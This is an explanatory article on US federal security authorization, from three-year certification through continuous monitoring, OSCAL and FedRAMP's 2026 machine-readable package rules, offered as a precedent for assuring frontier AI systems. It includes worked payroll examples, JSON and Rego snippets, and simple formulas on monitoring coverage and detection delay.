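# Compliance-as-code and continuous authorization in cybersecurity as a precedent for frontier AI assurance

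## How periodic security approval worked and why it was replaced

Compliance-as-code is the practice of writing security requirements, the checks on them and the resulting evidence as version-controlled files that software can run and compare. Under continuous authorization, an official keeps renewing the permission to run a computer system as new evidence comes in. Previously, officials approved a system once and reviewed it again years later. Both practices developed inside the US federal government, which has required some form of security sign-off for its computers since at least the 1980s, and both were reactions against a process that relied mostly on long written documents.

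A similar problem now arises in frontier AI assurance, the work of producing and checking evidence that the most capable AI systems, and the organizations running them, keep risk within stated limits. One way to organize that evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence comes from a particular model with particular tools and safeguards. After approval, the developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, and the argument may then describe a system that no longer exists. Federal security officials have worked on the equivalent problem for ordinary computer systems for about forty years, with many failures.

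### One system from plan to signature

A civilian agency can't run a payroll system, for example, until a senior official approves it. To get that approval, the agency follows the Risk Management Framework, a process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards. The framework originally had six steps: categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor it.

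The agency first rates the system low, moderate or high according to the harm that would follow if outsiders read its data (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody altered the data (a loss of integrity), or if the system went down (a loss of availability). The agency might rate a payroll system moderate because payroll is a tempting target for fraud.

The rating determines the agency's starting list of controls, which are required safeguards. For example, a control may require multifactor authentication for privileged accounts, screening for the people who administer the system, or a tested plan for restoring it after a failure. *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (Radack, 2011) sorts controls into management, operational and technical ones. The main federal catalog of controls is NIST SP 800-53. The agency adjusts the list to local conditions, puts the controls in place and records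 in the system security plan how it implemented each one.

Next, an assessor checks whether each control in the plan is in place, works as intended and meets the requirement. For systems rated moderate or high, NIST calls for an assessor with no stake in building or running them. Suppose the assessor finds that two administrators still log in with only a password, and that nobody has ever tried to restore the backups. Both findings go into a security assessment report. The agency fixes the logins that week. The backup problem will take longer to fix, so it goes into the plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness with an owner and a date for fixing it.

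The security plan, the assessment report and the list of weaknesses make up the authorization package, which goes to the authorizing official. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) describes this person as a senior manager who decides whether the risk of running the system is acceptable and, if so, explicitly accepts it. That decision is the authorization to operate, or ATO (the Defense Department says "authority to operate"). An ATO shows that a named person knew about the system's weaknesses and is responsible for the consequences. It doesn't certify that the system is secure, and the official can sign it with the backup problem still open.

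*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) maps these steps in the US Air Force. The process produces a signed memo with a start date, conditions and an expiry date. The authorization lasts until the system changes significantly, the threat changes, or three years pass. Monitoring, the last step, begins only after the memo is signed.

### From Circular A-130 to FISMA

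The three-year interval goes back at least to 1985, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Appendix III to its Circular A-130. *1989 Computer Security and Privacy Plans (CSPP) Review Project* (Gilbert, 1990) reprints the text. Agencies had to test a sensitive application before using it, have an official certify that its safeguards were adequate, and recertify it at least every three years. They also had to redo their risk analysis whenever a computer installation changed significantly. OMB's examples included adding a local area network or dial-up access, but each agency had to define a significant change for itself, and someone had to notice when one occurred.

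In the Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988, Congress added a requirement that every agency write a security plan for each system holding sensitive information and send a copy to NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) for comment. OMB's instructions, issued in July 1988, required agencies to report whether each control was in place, planned or not applicable. *Computer Security* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the instructions arrived 27 weeks before the plans were due and that most agencies took about half of that time to issue their own guidance. Some managers had only a few days to write their plans.

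Sixty-three civilian agencies submitted 1,583 plans and 441 defense organizations submitted 27,992, for a review team of at most 32 people. The civilian results looked very good, with 98 percent of the plans listing security training as in place or planned and 97 percent listing some risk assessment activity. But the reviewers doubted some of the answers, and some respondents, as Gilbert put it, appeared to have just "checked the boxes". Most plans gave only the status of each control, with no description, so the team couldn't tell what an agency meant by a control or whether it suited the system. In one plan for a payroll system, the agency ranked confidentiality above integrity and availability without explaining why, although fraud is the obvious worry with payroll. In 29 percent of plans, agencies marked certification and accreditation (the older name for the assess-and-approve steps)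 as not applicable.

Many of the defense papers were working accreditation documents, which the reviewers counted in their favor because people actually used them. But in several large batches, every accreditation document had the same date, usually very close to the day the batch went to the review team, so the reviewers wondered whether anyone had accredited all those systems beforehand.

NIST IR 4409, which published the team's conclusions, said it was unclear whether the plans were real planning instruments or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". Federal officials still quote this warning. The team did think the exercise had made agencies more aware of security.

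In the same year, GAO checked whether agencies had put their planned controls in place. Its auditors reviewed 22 plans containing 145 planned controls. A year after agencies had finished the plans, 38 percent of the controls were in place, although only 4 percent were due later than that. Agencies had completed none of the 14 planned certifications and accreditations. The auditors chose the plans mainly for the sensitivity of the systems, so 38 percent isn't an estimate for the whole government. They also took officials' word for what was in place, so if anything the figure is probably too high for these agencies. Officials blamed tight budgets and weak backing from senior management, and typically described the plans as "reporting requirements".

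Some of the weakness was in the plans' design. The plans omitted who was responsible for each planned control and what it was expected to cost, which made them of little use to managers. A plan of action and milestones fills part of that gap by listing an owner and a date for every item. The plans were also kept short deliberately, partly because it would be dangerous to send detailed accounts of a system's vulnerabilities around Washington. Outside reviewers therefore had little detail to assess, and agencies found their comments too general to use.

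In 1998, NIST responded to the complaints about inconsistency with SP 800-18, a guide that recommended a standard format for security plans. At the start of 2026, FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result, wrote that the plans in its older approval route were at best a minor improvement on the 1998 template. Those plans still consisted of prose answers to a series of questions, written by one person and read by another.

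In 2002 Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which required agencies to assess their controls as often as the risk warranted and at least once a year, but the three-year certification remained. By 2009 the State Department alone had spent about $130 million over six years on 95,000 pages of certification reports. The department's security chief, John Streufert, said much of the data was out of date by the time it was produced (Route Fifty, 2009).

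### Why a dated approval went stale

The payroll system changes every day, starting the morning after the signature. An administrator installs a patch. A contractor gets a temporary account that nobody will remember to close. Somebody publishes a flaw in the database software, which makes even the unchanged parts of the system less safe than they were when assessed. The authorizing official accepted the risk of the system as the assessor found it on one date, but the memo stays valid for up to three years. The condition about major changes doesn't help much, because none of these changes is major.

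This fault is separate from the one Gilbert's team found. A plan written only to satisfy a submission requirement was inadequate even on its first day, and it isn't obvious that checking more often would fix that.

The State Department was early to try continuous monitoring. In testimony to Congress from 2010, the State Department (2012) described a move away from the "snapshot in time" of the FISMA process. Its system, iPost, scanned servers and personal computers for weaknesses continuously, looked for bad configurations every 15 days, recalculated the most urgent repairs daily and gave senior managers a monthly letter grade from A+ to F. Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011) put the scans at one every 24 to 72 hours, which is less than continuous but still a large change from one every three years. iPost covered selected parts of the department's network. GAO's *Information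 Security* (2011), an audit of iPost, called continuous monitoring a significant change in how agencies handled security, but it also concluded, as Gomez (2011) reported, that iPost did not give managers a complete view of their risks.

In September 2011 NIST turned the idea into government-wide guidance with SP 800-137, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*. It defines continuous monitoring as maintaining awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. A footnote explains that "continuous" means only often enough to support those decisions, and that data is collected at discrete intervals no matter how frequently.

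OMB followed in November 2013 with a memo telling agencies to monitor their systems this way by 2017, according to FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014). In separate reporting instructions that month, OMB said that monitoring plus ongoing authorization would now meet the requirement to reauthorize every three years, provided that an agency's monitoring was mature enough and the authorizing official agreed.

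### Four ideas that people run together

Descriptions of the new approach tend to mix up machine-readable documents, automated checks, continuous monitoring and continuous authorization. An agency can have any one of these without the others, and mistaking one for another has caused a good deal of confusion about what these programs achieved.

A machine-readable document is one that a computer can process easily without human help and without losing meaning. The main federal example is OSCAL, a NIST format for security plans and related records. Software can sort, compare and convert such files, but the format doesn't ensure that their contents are true. The payroll manager may type "all administrators use multifactor authentication" into a structured file while two administrators still log in with only a password. FedRAMP's 2026 proposal distinguished machine-readable packages from deterministic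 telemetry, its term for reproducible data taken directly from a system's state. It proposed requiring the machine-readable format but only recommended the telemetry.

An automated check uses software to compare the state a system should be in with its actual state, as NIST described automated assessment in 2017. For the payroll system, a script could list every privileged account without multifactor authentication. The list should be empty, but in this example it has two names on it. Such a check doesn't require a structured security plan. The State Department was running its scans years before NIST and FedRAMP began work on OSCAL in 2016. Automated checks also don't have to be continuous. An agency that runs the script once, in the week before the assessor arrives, still assesses the system at only one point in time, as it did before automation.

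Continuous monitoring means checking security controls on a schedule and responding to what the checks find. It can be manual, as when a supervisor reviews the list of administrators by hand every month. For some controls there is little alternative, because no scanner can check whether an agency screened its staff properly. NIST says agencies must regularly assess every control, including those they can't easily automate. An agency can also monitor continuously without changing how it approves systems. The State Department ran scans for years while the three-year rule was still in force.

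Continuous authorization is a repeated human decision about risk. NIST calls it ongoing authorization, and the Defense Department has its own version, the continuous authority to operate (cATO). NIST lists it as a separate outcome from ongoing assessment, and the process Dempsey and colleagues describe shows why. The system first needs an ordinary initial authorization, after a complete review of its controls. An official then reviews current evidence at an agreed frequency (their example is weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate and monthly for low) and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. Certain events trigger an immediate review, such as a new threat, a jump in the number of weaknesses, a significant change to the system or the arrival of a new authorizing official. If a catastrophic breach, a breakdown of the monitoring program or another event pushes the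 risk above the organization's stated tolerance, the agency may need a full reauthorization.

Dempsey and colleagues thought it impractical for the official to do all of this unless software did a substantial part of the monitoring, but they allowed manual evidence wherever the tools fell short. Under NIST's guidance, an organization may drop the expiry date from the memo only if its monitoring is robust enough to give the official near real-time information. An agency that dropped the date and collected no new evidence would be worse off than under the old rules, which at least made an authorization expire after three years.

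## Writing security requirements as data: OSCAL

Before software can compare an agency's approved system with the running one, the agency has to write its requirements in a machine-readable format. The main federal format is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. It covers the whole authorization package, the control catalog the package is based on, and the product descriptions used in it.

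OSCAL is a set of templates for data files. NIST calls each template a model, and its *Layers and Models* groups the models into three layers. The control layer holds the requirements, the implementation layer describes how a system meets them, and the assessment layer records the results of checking the system. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025), a NIST draft from early December 2025, lists seven released models. Ten days later NIST added an eighth, Control Mapping, in version 1.2.0, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2025). Control Mapping links the controls of one framework to those of another and is not part of the chain from requirement to repair.

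### One control through seven files

In the earlier payroll example, nobody will remember to close the contractor's temporary account. SP 800-53 addresses this with control AC-2(3), "Disable Accounts", which requires an organization to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy or have been idle for longer than a period the organization chooses. FedRAMP (2026) lists the control for moderate systems but not for low ones. The rest of this example is invented.

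The first model is the catalog. NIST writes the catalog for SP 800-53, and any other body that issues controls can write its own. A catalog contains the text of each control, the objectives and methods for assessing it, and parameters, which are blanks for the organization to fill in, such as the number of days an account may sit idle in AC-2(3). Every control in an OSCAL file has to originate in a catalog, so a catalog doesn't refer to any other model.

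A profile is a baseline, meaning a selection of controls with local changes. The body that sets the rules for a group of systems, such as FedRAMP or an agency's security office, writes the profile. The profile points to the catalog or other profile it customizes. The payroll agency's profile for moderate systems imports AC-2(3) and fills in the blank with 45 days.

The component definition usually comes from a vendor. It describes how a product, policy or process can satisfy particular controls, and with which settings, and it points to the catalog or profile that contains those controls. The maker of the agency's staff directory might write that the software disables idle accounts automatically once an administrator sets a limit. The people writing the security plan can import and adapt this text instead of writing their own, but they might forget to set the limit.

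The system's owner is responsible for the system security plan, which imports the profile and describes how the system meets each control. The payroll entry might look like this, with several required fields left out and the identifiers cut short:

```json
{
  "control-id": "ac-2.3",
  "set-parameters": [
    { "param-id": "ac-02.03_odp.02", "values": ["45 days"] }
  ],
  "by-components": [
    {
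      "component-uuid": "7c1e...",
      "description": "The staff directory disables idle accounts.",
      "implementation-status": { "state": "implemented" }
    }
  ]
}
```

This would take one sentence in a Word document, but OSCAL gives the control, the time limit and the status each a fixed place, so a program can read a thousand plans and list every system with a limit longer than 45 days. A person still writes the description as ordinary text.

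Next, the assessor writes an assessment plan, which imports the security plan and sets out the scope, timing and activities. For AC-2(3), the assessor plans to list every enabled account in the directory and in the payroll database, and compare each account's last login with the 45-day limit.

The assessment results import the assessment plan and contain the evidence and findings. An assessor can write this file by hand or generate it with a tool. *OSCAL*, a page in the documentation for the checking tool Lula, describes a command that generates the file and marks each finding as satisfied or not satisfied. In the payroll system, the assessor finds a contractor's account still open after 118 idle days. The account exists only in the database, outside the directory's control.

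```json
{
  "title": "Idle contractor account still enabled",
  "target": {
    "type": "statement-id",
    "target-id": "ac-2.3_smt.d",
    "status": { "state": "not-satisfied" }
  },
  "related-risks": [ { "risk-uuid": "b40a..." } ]
}
```

The system's owner then copies the open risk into the plan of action and milestones. This file also imports the security plan, and its new item lists the same risk identifier, b40a, with the planned repair. The database administrator will disable the account by Friday and move all database logins under the directory by 30 April. NIST's lecture slides *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models* show the route from such an item back to the security plan, the profile and the catalog. An official who wants to know why the administrator is moving the logins can follow this route to one line of SP 800-53.

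### Identifiers, suppliers and file formats

The example depends on identifiers. A control identifier such as ac-2.3 refers to the same control in every file that uses the NIST catalog. Components, findings and risks have UUIDs, long strings that practically never repeat, so an agency and its assessor can create them separately and combine their files later. If the agency cuts the idle limit to 30 days, its software can follow the identifiers from the profile to every plan that still has the 45-day limit.

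They also help with inherited controls, which someone else carries out for the system. The payroll database may run in a commercial cloud, where the agency can't disable the accounts of the supplier's engineers. In OSCAL, the supplier can state in its own security plan what it provides (disabling its engineers' idle accounts) and what it leaves to customers (managing their own users). The agency's plan refers to those statements by identifier, so if the supplier later changes one, the agency can find every system that relied on it. Until somebody checks the supplier's accounts, though, the agency is only taking the supplier's word. In their December draft, Iorga and Nguyen described a separate model for shared responsibility as still in development.

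An agency can store OSCAL files in XML, JSON or YAML, three common text formats for structured data. NIST defines each model once and derives the formats from that definition, so software can convert a file from one format to another without losing anything. The files for version 1.2.2 on SourceForge (2026) include converters from XML to JSON and back for every model. YAML requires less conversion work because any JSON file is also valid YAML.

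This guarantee doesn't extend beyond OSCAL. Computers have been converting data between formats for more than 50 years, and FedRAMP has argued that nobody therefore needs a single universal format. But a conversion loses information whenever the second format has no place for something in the first.

### What validation can't establish

NIST requires OSCAL tools to check that a file is both well formed and valid. A file is well formed if software can parse it, so one missing bracket in the payroll entry is enough to make it fail. It is valid if it also fits the schema, the formal description of which fields a model has, which are compulsory and what type of data goes in each. OSCAL also has rules about references within a file. For example, NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* requires any role assigned to a responsible party to appear in the file's list of roles.

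These checks catch many clerical errors if the schema is right. *OSCAL 1.0.4 Release* reports that the JSON schemas shipped with version 1.0.3 lacked the correct patterns for some data types, so invalid data could pass validation.

Validation establishes that the owner made a claim in the right form, but somebody has to look at the accounts to find out whether the claim is true. Even a perfect schema isn't connected to the payroll system. The entry with the status "implemented" was valid both before and after the assessment, even though the contractor's account stayed open for 118 days. The model also accepts any text as a parameter value, so a time limit of "45 kilograms" would probably have passed too.

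In its proposal of early 2026, FedRAMP defined deterministic telemetry as verifiable data that comes straight from an authoritative source and records facts about a system's state, configuration or behavior that somebody else could observe again. An export of all enabled accounts with their last logins would qualify, because a second person could run the same query on the same state and get the same list. A paragraph about account management wouldn't, whether an employee or a language model wrote it. FedRAMP explicitly excluded the output of generative AI, on the grounds that probabilistic inference is not a factual record of the system. Being machine-generated and machine-readable is therefore not enough, since a language model's text may well be both.

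Telemetry can also mislead. A query of the staff directory would have returned an accurate list that omitted the contractor's account, because that account was in the database. A person still has to choose which sources to query, and the assessor in the example got the right answer only because they had planned to check both.

### Why almost nobody submitted it

In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations through Rev5, its older route, which relies on SP 800-53 controls and written plans. None of the submissions used OSCAL. FedRAMP was also piloting 20x, a newer route based on measured outcomes. Participants in the first pilot had to supply machine-readable materials, but none of the formal participants used OSCAL to do so.

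FedRAMP describes this as a "chicken or the egg" problem. Agencies have little reason to buy tools that read machine-readable packages until providers produce them, and providers gain little from structured data if reviewers will read the packages by eye. FedRAMP decided that the change had to begin outside government, even if agencies at first used the files only to generate traditional documents.

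That fits the Rev5 figure fairly well. It fits the pilot less well, because those companies had to produce machine-readable files anyway and still chose another structure. A simpler explanation is that OSCAL is hard to use. OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by an industry group, lists the feedback the group received. People found OSCAL technically viable and liked its openness and its support for several frameworks, but they also found it too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They complained that its flexibility creates ambiguity. Two providers can put the same fact in different places and both have valid files, which makes it harder to write software that reads them. These complaints are more convincing because the group reporting them exists to promote OSCAL.

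FedRAMP may also have contributed to the absence of OSCAL submissions. The Foundation's timeline lists the first OSCAL submissions to FedRAMP in 2022, the program office's "Fresh Start" with the format in 2024, and "OSCAL Shut Down" in 2025. The slides don't explain what shut down, but if FedRAMP stopped supporting OSCAL that year, the absence of submissions is weaker evidence of industry indifference than FedRAMP suggested.

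NIST's case for OSCAL is based on reuse. Iorga and Nguyen compare it to the standard shipping container, which ended the need to handle each cargo differently. With OSCAL, a vendor could describe its product once for all customers, an agency could change tools without retyping its plans, and an assessor could spend less time reformatting documents. Iorga, who directs the OSCAL program, told a conference that one design goal was to "compress months of audit into minutes", as MeriTalk reported. That goal is plausible for comparing documents, but much less so for testing whether backups can be restored.

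OSCAL has had more success outside FedRAMP, although much of it consists of publishing controls and building tools. The Australian government publishes its Information Security Manual as OSCAL catalogs and profiles. Iorga and Nguyen also name Singapore's government, IBM/Red Hat, Google and Amazon Web Services as supporters. ServiceNow's *CAM OSCAL* describes import and export for catalogs, profiles, security plans and plans of action in a widely sold workflow product. Veterans Affairs announced that it was the first federal agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL to the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, ahead of a White House deadline of July 2026 (MeriTalk carried the announcement). These examples show that large organizations can handle the format, but not that it made any of their systems faster to approve.

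NIST still maintains OSCAL, and the latest release is 1.2.3 (*OSCAL v1.2.3 Reference*). ServiceNow's documentation refers to version 1.1.2, which came out in December 2023 (*OSCAL News*). The comment period for Iorga and Nguyen's paper closed in January 2026, but the publication list in NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* (2018), a page last updated on 12 August 2026, still gives the paper's status as "Draft".

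### The 2026 mandate

In early 2026 FedRAMP proposed, in RFC-0024, to accept new Rev5 packages only in an approved machine-readable format from 30 September 2026, with no exceptions. Providers that already had a FedRAMP certification (the new name for an authorization) would have had to convert their packages by their next annual assessment. Any that failed to do so would have lost their certification after 30 September 2027 and had to start again with a new one.

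Even this proposal didn't make OSCAL compulsory. OSCAL was one approved format, and any five certified providers could get another approved by agreeing to use it and maintain it in the public domain. FedRAMP encouraged companies to compete with OSCAL or replace it, and planned to drop any approved format that no provider adopted within a year. The requirement also dealt more with how information was structured than with whether it was accurate, since FedRAMP left telemetry optional. But a provider that didn't generate its diagrams from telemetry would have received a public warning that they were "artisanal artifacts" and possibly unreliable.

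Comments on RFC-0024 closed on 11 March. Two weeks later FedRAMP published notice NTC-0009, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). A significant majority of the comments expressed deep concern about how complex it would be to convert material that companies had built up by hand over years, and nearly everyone asked for more time. More than 500 cloud services had Rev5 certifications, and FedRAMP wrote that it couldn't simply abandon them.

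It therefore scaled back the proposal considerably. Only Class D, the new name for systems rated high, would need comprehensive machine-readable data. The lower classes could keep most of their material in semi-structured text much like the existing documents, but not in Word or Excel files. Existing providers would have until their first annual assessment after 1 November 2027 to comply. Class D providers would update their packages for significant changes twice a year, whereas the proposal had required every provider to do so by the end of the month after each change.

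FedRAMP also refused to build conversion software, which it estimated would take several years and three to five times its budget or more. It left the job to industry, with the OSCAL Foundation as an informal partner. The Foundation had itself complained about the shortage of tools, so this decision handed much of that problem back to it.

The final rules came out on 24 June 2026 and differ from both earlier versions. Where a rule has a FedRAMP JSON schema, providers must supply JSON files that are valid against it, unless the rule makes an exception. The requirement covers both Rev5 and 20x and doesn't mention OSCAL. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) replaces the system security plan with a record that providers in Classes B, C and D must maintain in both human-readable and JSON form. For each SP 800-53 control, a Rev5 provider gives the parameter values, the implementation status,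 the mechanisms (including anything it inherits from another cloud service), its own checks and the results of independent checks.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everybody on 1 January 2027. New Rev5 certifications must include the Security Decision Record from that date. Existing holders have until 1 August 2027, with a grace period that ends at their first independent assessment started after that. FedRAMP will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications, the older route, on 11 June 2027, so the new format will apply to only a few months of new applicants on that route.

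FedRAMP accurately describes its schemas as lightweight. In the schema that FedRAMP (2026) published for the Security Decision Record, providers describe how they implement a control in a free-text field, and the permitted types of evidence include screenshots as well as logs and configurations. Only two items are required at the top level, a link to the package overview and a list of FedRAMP requirements. The list has no minimum length, so a file with a working link and an empty list would pass. The rule gives five options for a control's status, including "Planned", but the schema gives only three and omits "Planned".

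The commenters wanted something easier to adopt than OSCAL. A light schema is easier, but it leaves more of the checking to people. FedRAMP makes providers responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything in the package, including what third parties supply for them. Independent assessors must also examine it in every class except A, where their review is optional.

FedRAMP (2026) still requires agencies to ensure that their governance and inventory tools can produce and read both OSCAL and JSON, although no provider has to send an OSCAL package. A provider that already has an OSCAL security plan can't just submit it as its Security Decision Record, because even in JSON the plan has a different structure and lacks the two items that FedRAMP's schema requires.

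Many vendors still wrongly say that FedRAMP requires OSCAL. In August 2026, Rivera (2026), in *Your Compliance Team Just Handed Engineering a New Deliverable. It's Called OSCAL*, told software teams that RFC-0024 requires cloud providers to submit packages in OSCAL from 30 September. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP Changed Its Vocabulary — and Its Operating Model* lists "OSCAL or revoked" as the rule for September 2027. As late as 20 October, Knox Systems' *What Is OSCAL?* (2026) called OSCAL the mandated format. All three treat the dates or penalties of a superseded proposal as still in force and omit that the proposal allowed other formats. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, correctly describes the new requirement as machine-readable JSON.

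## Turning a requirement into an automatic check

Suppose a payroll system's security plan requires accounts to lock after three failed logins, but one server allows five. Software can find the mismatch by reading the setting on each server and comparing it with the plan, and it can check far more often than a person can. NIST's guide to this method is IR 8011, a series of reports that began in 2017. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025) is a draft of a new version of the first volume. The login limit is an example from that draft, and the payroll details are invented.

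### From a sentence to a response

Before a program can check compliance with the sentence in the plan, somebody has to turn it into a testable condition. That means deciding which machines it applies to, which setting on each machine holds the limit, and whether a limit of two would comply. Takamura and Licata call the result the desired state specification. They treat a mismatch in either direction as a possible problem, so a server that locks accounts after two attempts would produce a finding unless the condition says "three or fewer".

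Next, a collector reads the actual state, and a rule engine compares it with the condition. For the login limit, the engine compares the number set on each server with the number in the condition. To find unauthorized devices, the software takes the list of everything on the network and removes every device on the approved list, and any device left is a finding.

The result should include a time and a source. For example, it might record that server pay-db-02 had a limit of five when three or fewer was expected, as read from the server's own configuration at 06:00 on 3 March. The time shows how old the reading is, and the source lets someone else repeat it. A tool can store all this in an OSCAL results file. The tool also needs a way to record that it couldn't reach a server, so that a check that didn't run isn't counted as a pass.

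In the last step, the software responds to the finding. It can log it for later, warn somebody who can fix it, or block something, for instance by refusing a change or disconnecting a machine. Blocking isn't always safest. Disconnecting a payroll server on payday because of its login limit would probably do more harm than the limit itself.

A comparison also doesn't show which side is wrong. In one of Takamura and Licata's cases, an administrator connects machines that nobody has patched or added to the inventory. In another, the administrator has properly patched and authorized the machines but forgotten to add them to the inventory. Both cases produce the same finding, but the first requires fixing the machines and the second requires fixing the inventory. The draft therefore assigns each response to a named role. One person can remove an unknown device, another can authorize it, and the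 authorizing official can accept the risk of leaving it there.

A finding also doesn't show which control failed. A limit of five could come from a fault in the control on failed logins, the one on account management or the one on baseline configurations. NIST accepts this ambiguity on purpose because it prefers to test whether a group of controls achieves its common goal. An assessor who tests each control separately might find that they all work and miss that they don't achieve that goal together. Somebody then has to trace each failure back to its cause.

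### SCAP and policy-as-code

The early form of this pipeline is the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of NIST specifications that lets different scanners run the same checks. It includes XCCDF, a language for writing checklists, and OVAL, a language for testing machines that the nonprofit MITRE developed. Redondo López explains in his course slides that a tool can use OVAL to represent a machine's configuration, test whether the machine is in a certain state (such as having a particular patch) and report the result. XCCDF allows more outcomes than pass and fail, including "error", "unknown" and "not checked".

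The Defense Department applies this to its configuration guides, the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). Each guide covers a product, such as a version of Windows, or a kind of product, and each rule gives the steps for checking and correcting a setting. The department also publishes SCAP files for some products that let a scanner check many of the rules, and administrators check the rest by hand.

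Policy-as-code engines are newer and more general. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source rule engine with its own language, Rego. A rule that finds privileged accounts without multifactor authentication could look like this:

```rego
package payroll

deny contains msg if {
  some account in input.accounts
  account.privileged
  not account.mfa_enabled
  msg := sprintf("%s has no multifactor authentication", [account.name])
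}
```

OPA covers only the rule-engine step. Another program has to collect the accounts and pass them in, and another has to act on the result. If the collector breaks and sends an empty list, the rule reports no problems, just as it would if every account were compliant. The agency needs a second rule that fails when the list is empty or suspiciously short.

InSpec, a tool from the software company Chef, combines the collector with the rule engine. An engineer writes the expected settings in a fairly readable language, and InSpec connects to a running machine, reads the settings and reports which ones match.

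An agency can run checks like these before or after a change goes live. Before deployment, the software examines the files that describe the planned change, such as a new administrator account with multifactor authentication turned off. Blocking the change at this point causes little disruption because nobody is using the account yet. But the check covers only changes that go through the deployment process, so it misses accounts that an administrator creates by hand.

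A check on the running system can find that account, but the account will have been open since two in the morning, and disabling it might lock out the person repairing the payroll. An agency needs both kinds of check. IR 8011 covers checks on the running system.

### The accounts nobody checked

In another invented example, a department has 1,000 privileged accounts. Its tool reads 940 of them and finds multifactor authentication on 930. The dashboard divides 930 by 940 and shows 98.9 percent.

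The other 60 accounts are in databases that the tool can't read. The true rate is 93 percent (930 out of 1,000) if none of them has multifactor authentication, and 99 percent if all of them do. The dashboard lists 10 unprotected accounts, but the real number could be anywhere from 10 to 70.

In general, if N accounts exist, the tool reads m of them and k pass, then

k/N ≤ true pass rate ≤ (k + N − m)/N

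The gap between the two bounds is (N − m)/N, the share of accounts the tool didn't read. Here it is six percentage points, and reading the same 940 accounts more often won't narrow it.

The dashboard's figure is correct only if the unread accounts pass at the same rate as the others. That seems optimistic, because a database that the monitoring tool can't reach may well be outside the central login rules too, as the contractor's forgotten account was. If half of the 60 unread accounts lack multifactor authentication, the true rate is 96 percent and 40 accounts are unprotected, four times as many as the dashboard lists.

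The bounds also assume that every reading is right. If up to *a* of the passes are wrong and up to *b* of the failures are false alarms, the lower bound falls to (k − a)/N and the upper bound rises to (k + b + N − m)/N.

They also assume that somebody knows N. If the department takes N from the tool's own list, then N equals m and the coverage looks perfect. N has to come from another source, such as the user tables inside each database. Takamura and Licata recommend tracking completeness, the percentage of devices that supply complete data, with an alarm when it falls below a set threshold. They warn that incomplete data tends to understate the total risk. Their measure has the same weakness, though, because a device missing from the inventory can't lower the percentage.

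### How long a fault goes unnoticed

NIST's other main measure of quality is timeliness. Suppose faults start at random times and persist until somebody fixes them, and the next check always catches them. If the checks are T days apart, a fault that starts u days after one check goes undetected for T − u days. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, the mean delay in detection is T/2.

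| Time between checks | Mean delay | Longest delay | Chance of catching a fault that lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 182.5 days | 365 days | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3.3% |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 3 days | 33% |

Going from yearly to monthly checks cuts the average detection delay by about 168 days, and going from monthly to three-day checks cuts it by another 13.5. NIST warned in 2017 that attackers mostly use automated methods and are likely to exploit a useful weakness very quickly, so the second cut may still matter a lot. But the system stays exposed until the weakness is repaired. If repairs take two months, checking every three days instead of every month shortens the exposure only modestly.

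The last column covers faults that may not persist until the next check. A fault that lasts L days, where L is less than T, is present at a check with probability L/T. An attacker who turns off multifactor authentication for a day would therefore almost certainly escape a monthly check. Takamura and Licata note that a test triggered by the change itself is the most timely, but isn't always feasible.

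Running a check more often can also make up for the times it misses a fault. If a check runs every T days and each run has an independent chance q of catching the fault, the mean delay before detection is T(1/q − 1/2) days. A monthly check that catches the fault half the time takes 45 days on average, and running it every three days cuts the average to 4.5 days.

None of this helps when the check tests the wrong thing. Suppose the check reads a field that records whether each administrator has registered a phone for multifactor authentication, but the payroll database still has an old login page that accepts a password alone. Every administrator has registered a phone, so they all pass, even though two of them still use the old page. Here q is zero, and the department wouldn't find those two even if it ran the check every minute. A later section covers real cases of misleading passes.

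A sound check can still give wrong results if its input is wrong. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, worked on industrial control systems, which operators often can't scan because the scan might disrupt them. Their software uses a language model to extract a list of equipment from a written description, then looks up known vulnerabilities in official databases. In five runs on a fictional water utility, it found 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it should have, and the database lookups produced no fabricated ones. But the equipment list had an error rate of 12.5 percent. As a result, some findings were real vulnerabilities that didn't apply to the utility, at a rate Muth and Margraf put at 8.5 percent. Repeating the lookups every hour wouldn't remove those. They argue, reasonably, that the errors are at least concentrated in one list, which a person who knows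 the plant can review.

NIST's rule for replacing manual checks is weak on this point. IR 8011 lets automated testing replace a manual method once it is at least as complete and as timely. By that rule, the phone-registration check could replace having a person try to log in with only a password. NIST's underlying criterion is better because it requires an equal or higher chance of detecting faults, which the phone check would not provide.

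### Which controls software can test

Takamura and Licata state that software can test some controls only partly and others not at all. IR 8011 doesn't settle what share of SP 800-53 falls into each group. To find controls that software might test, NIST searches the catalog by keyword. An item that contains "inventory", for example, counts as relevant to managing hardware. A person then checks how assessors are supposed to judge the item and decides whether software could do it. Takamura, Licata and Pillitteri (2023) acknowledge in *Automation Support for Control Assessments* that searching with the wrong keywords can miss relevant controls.

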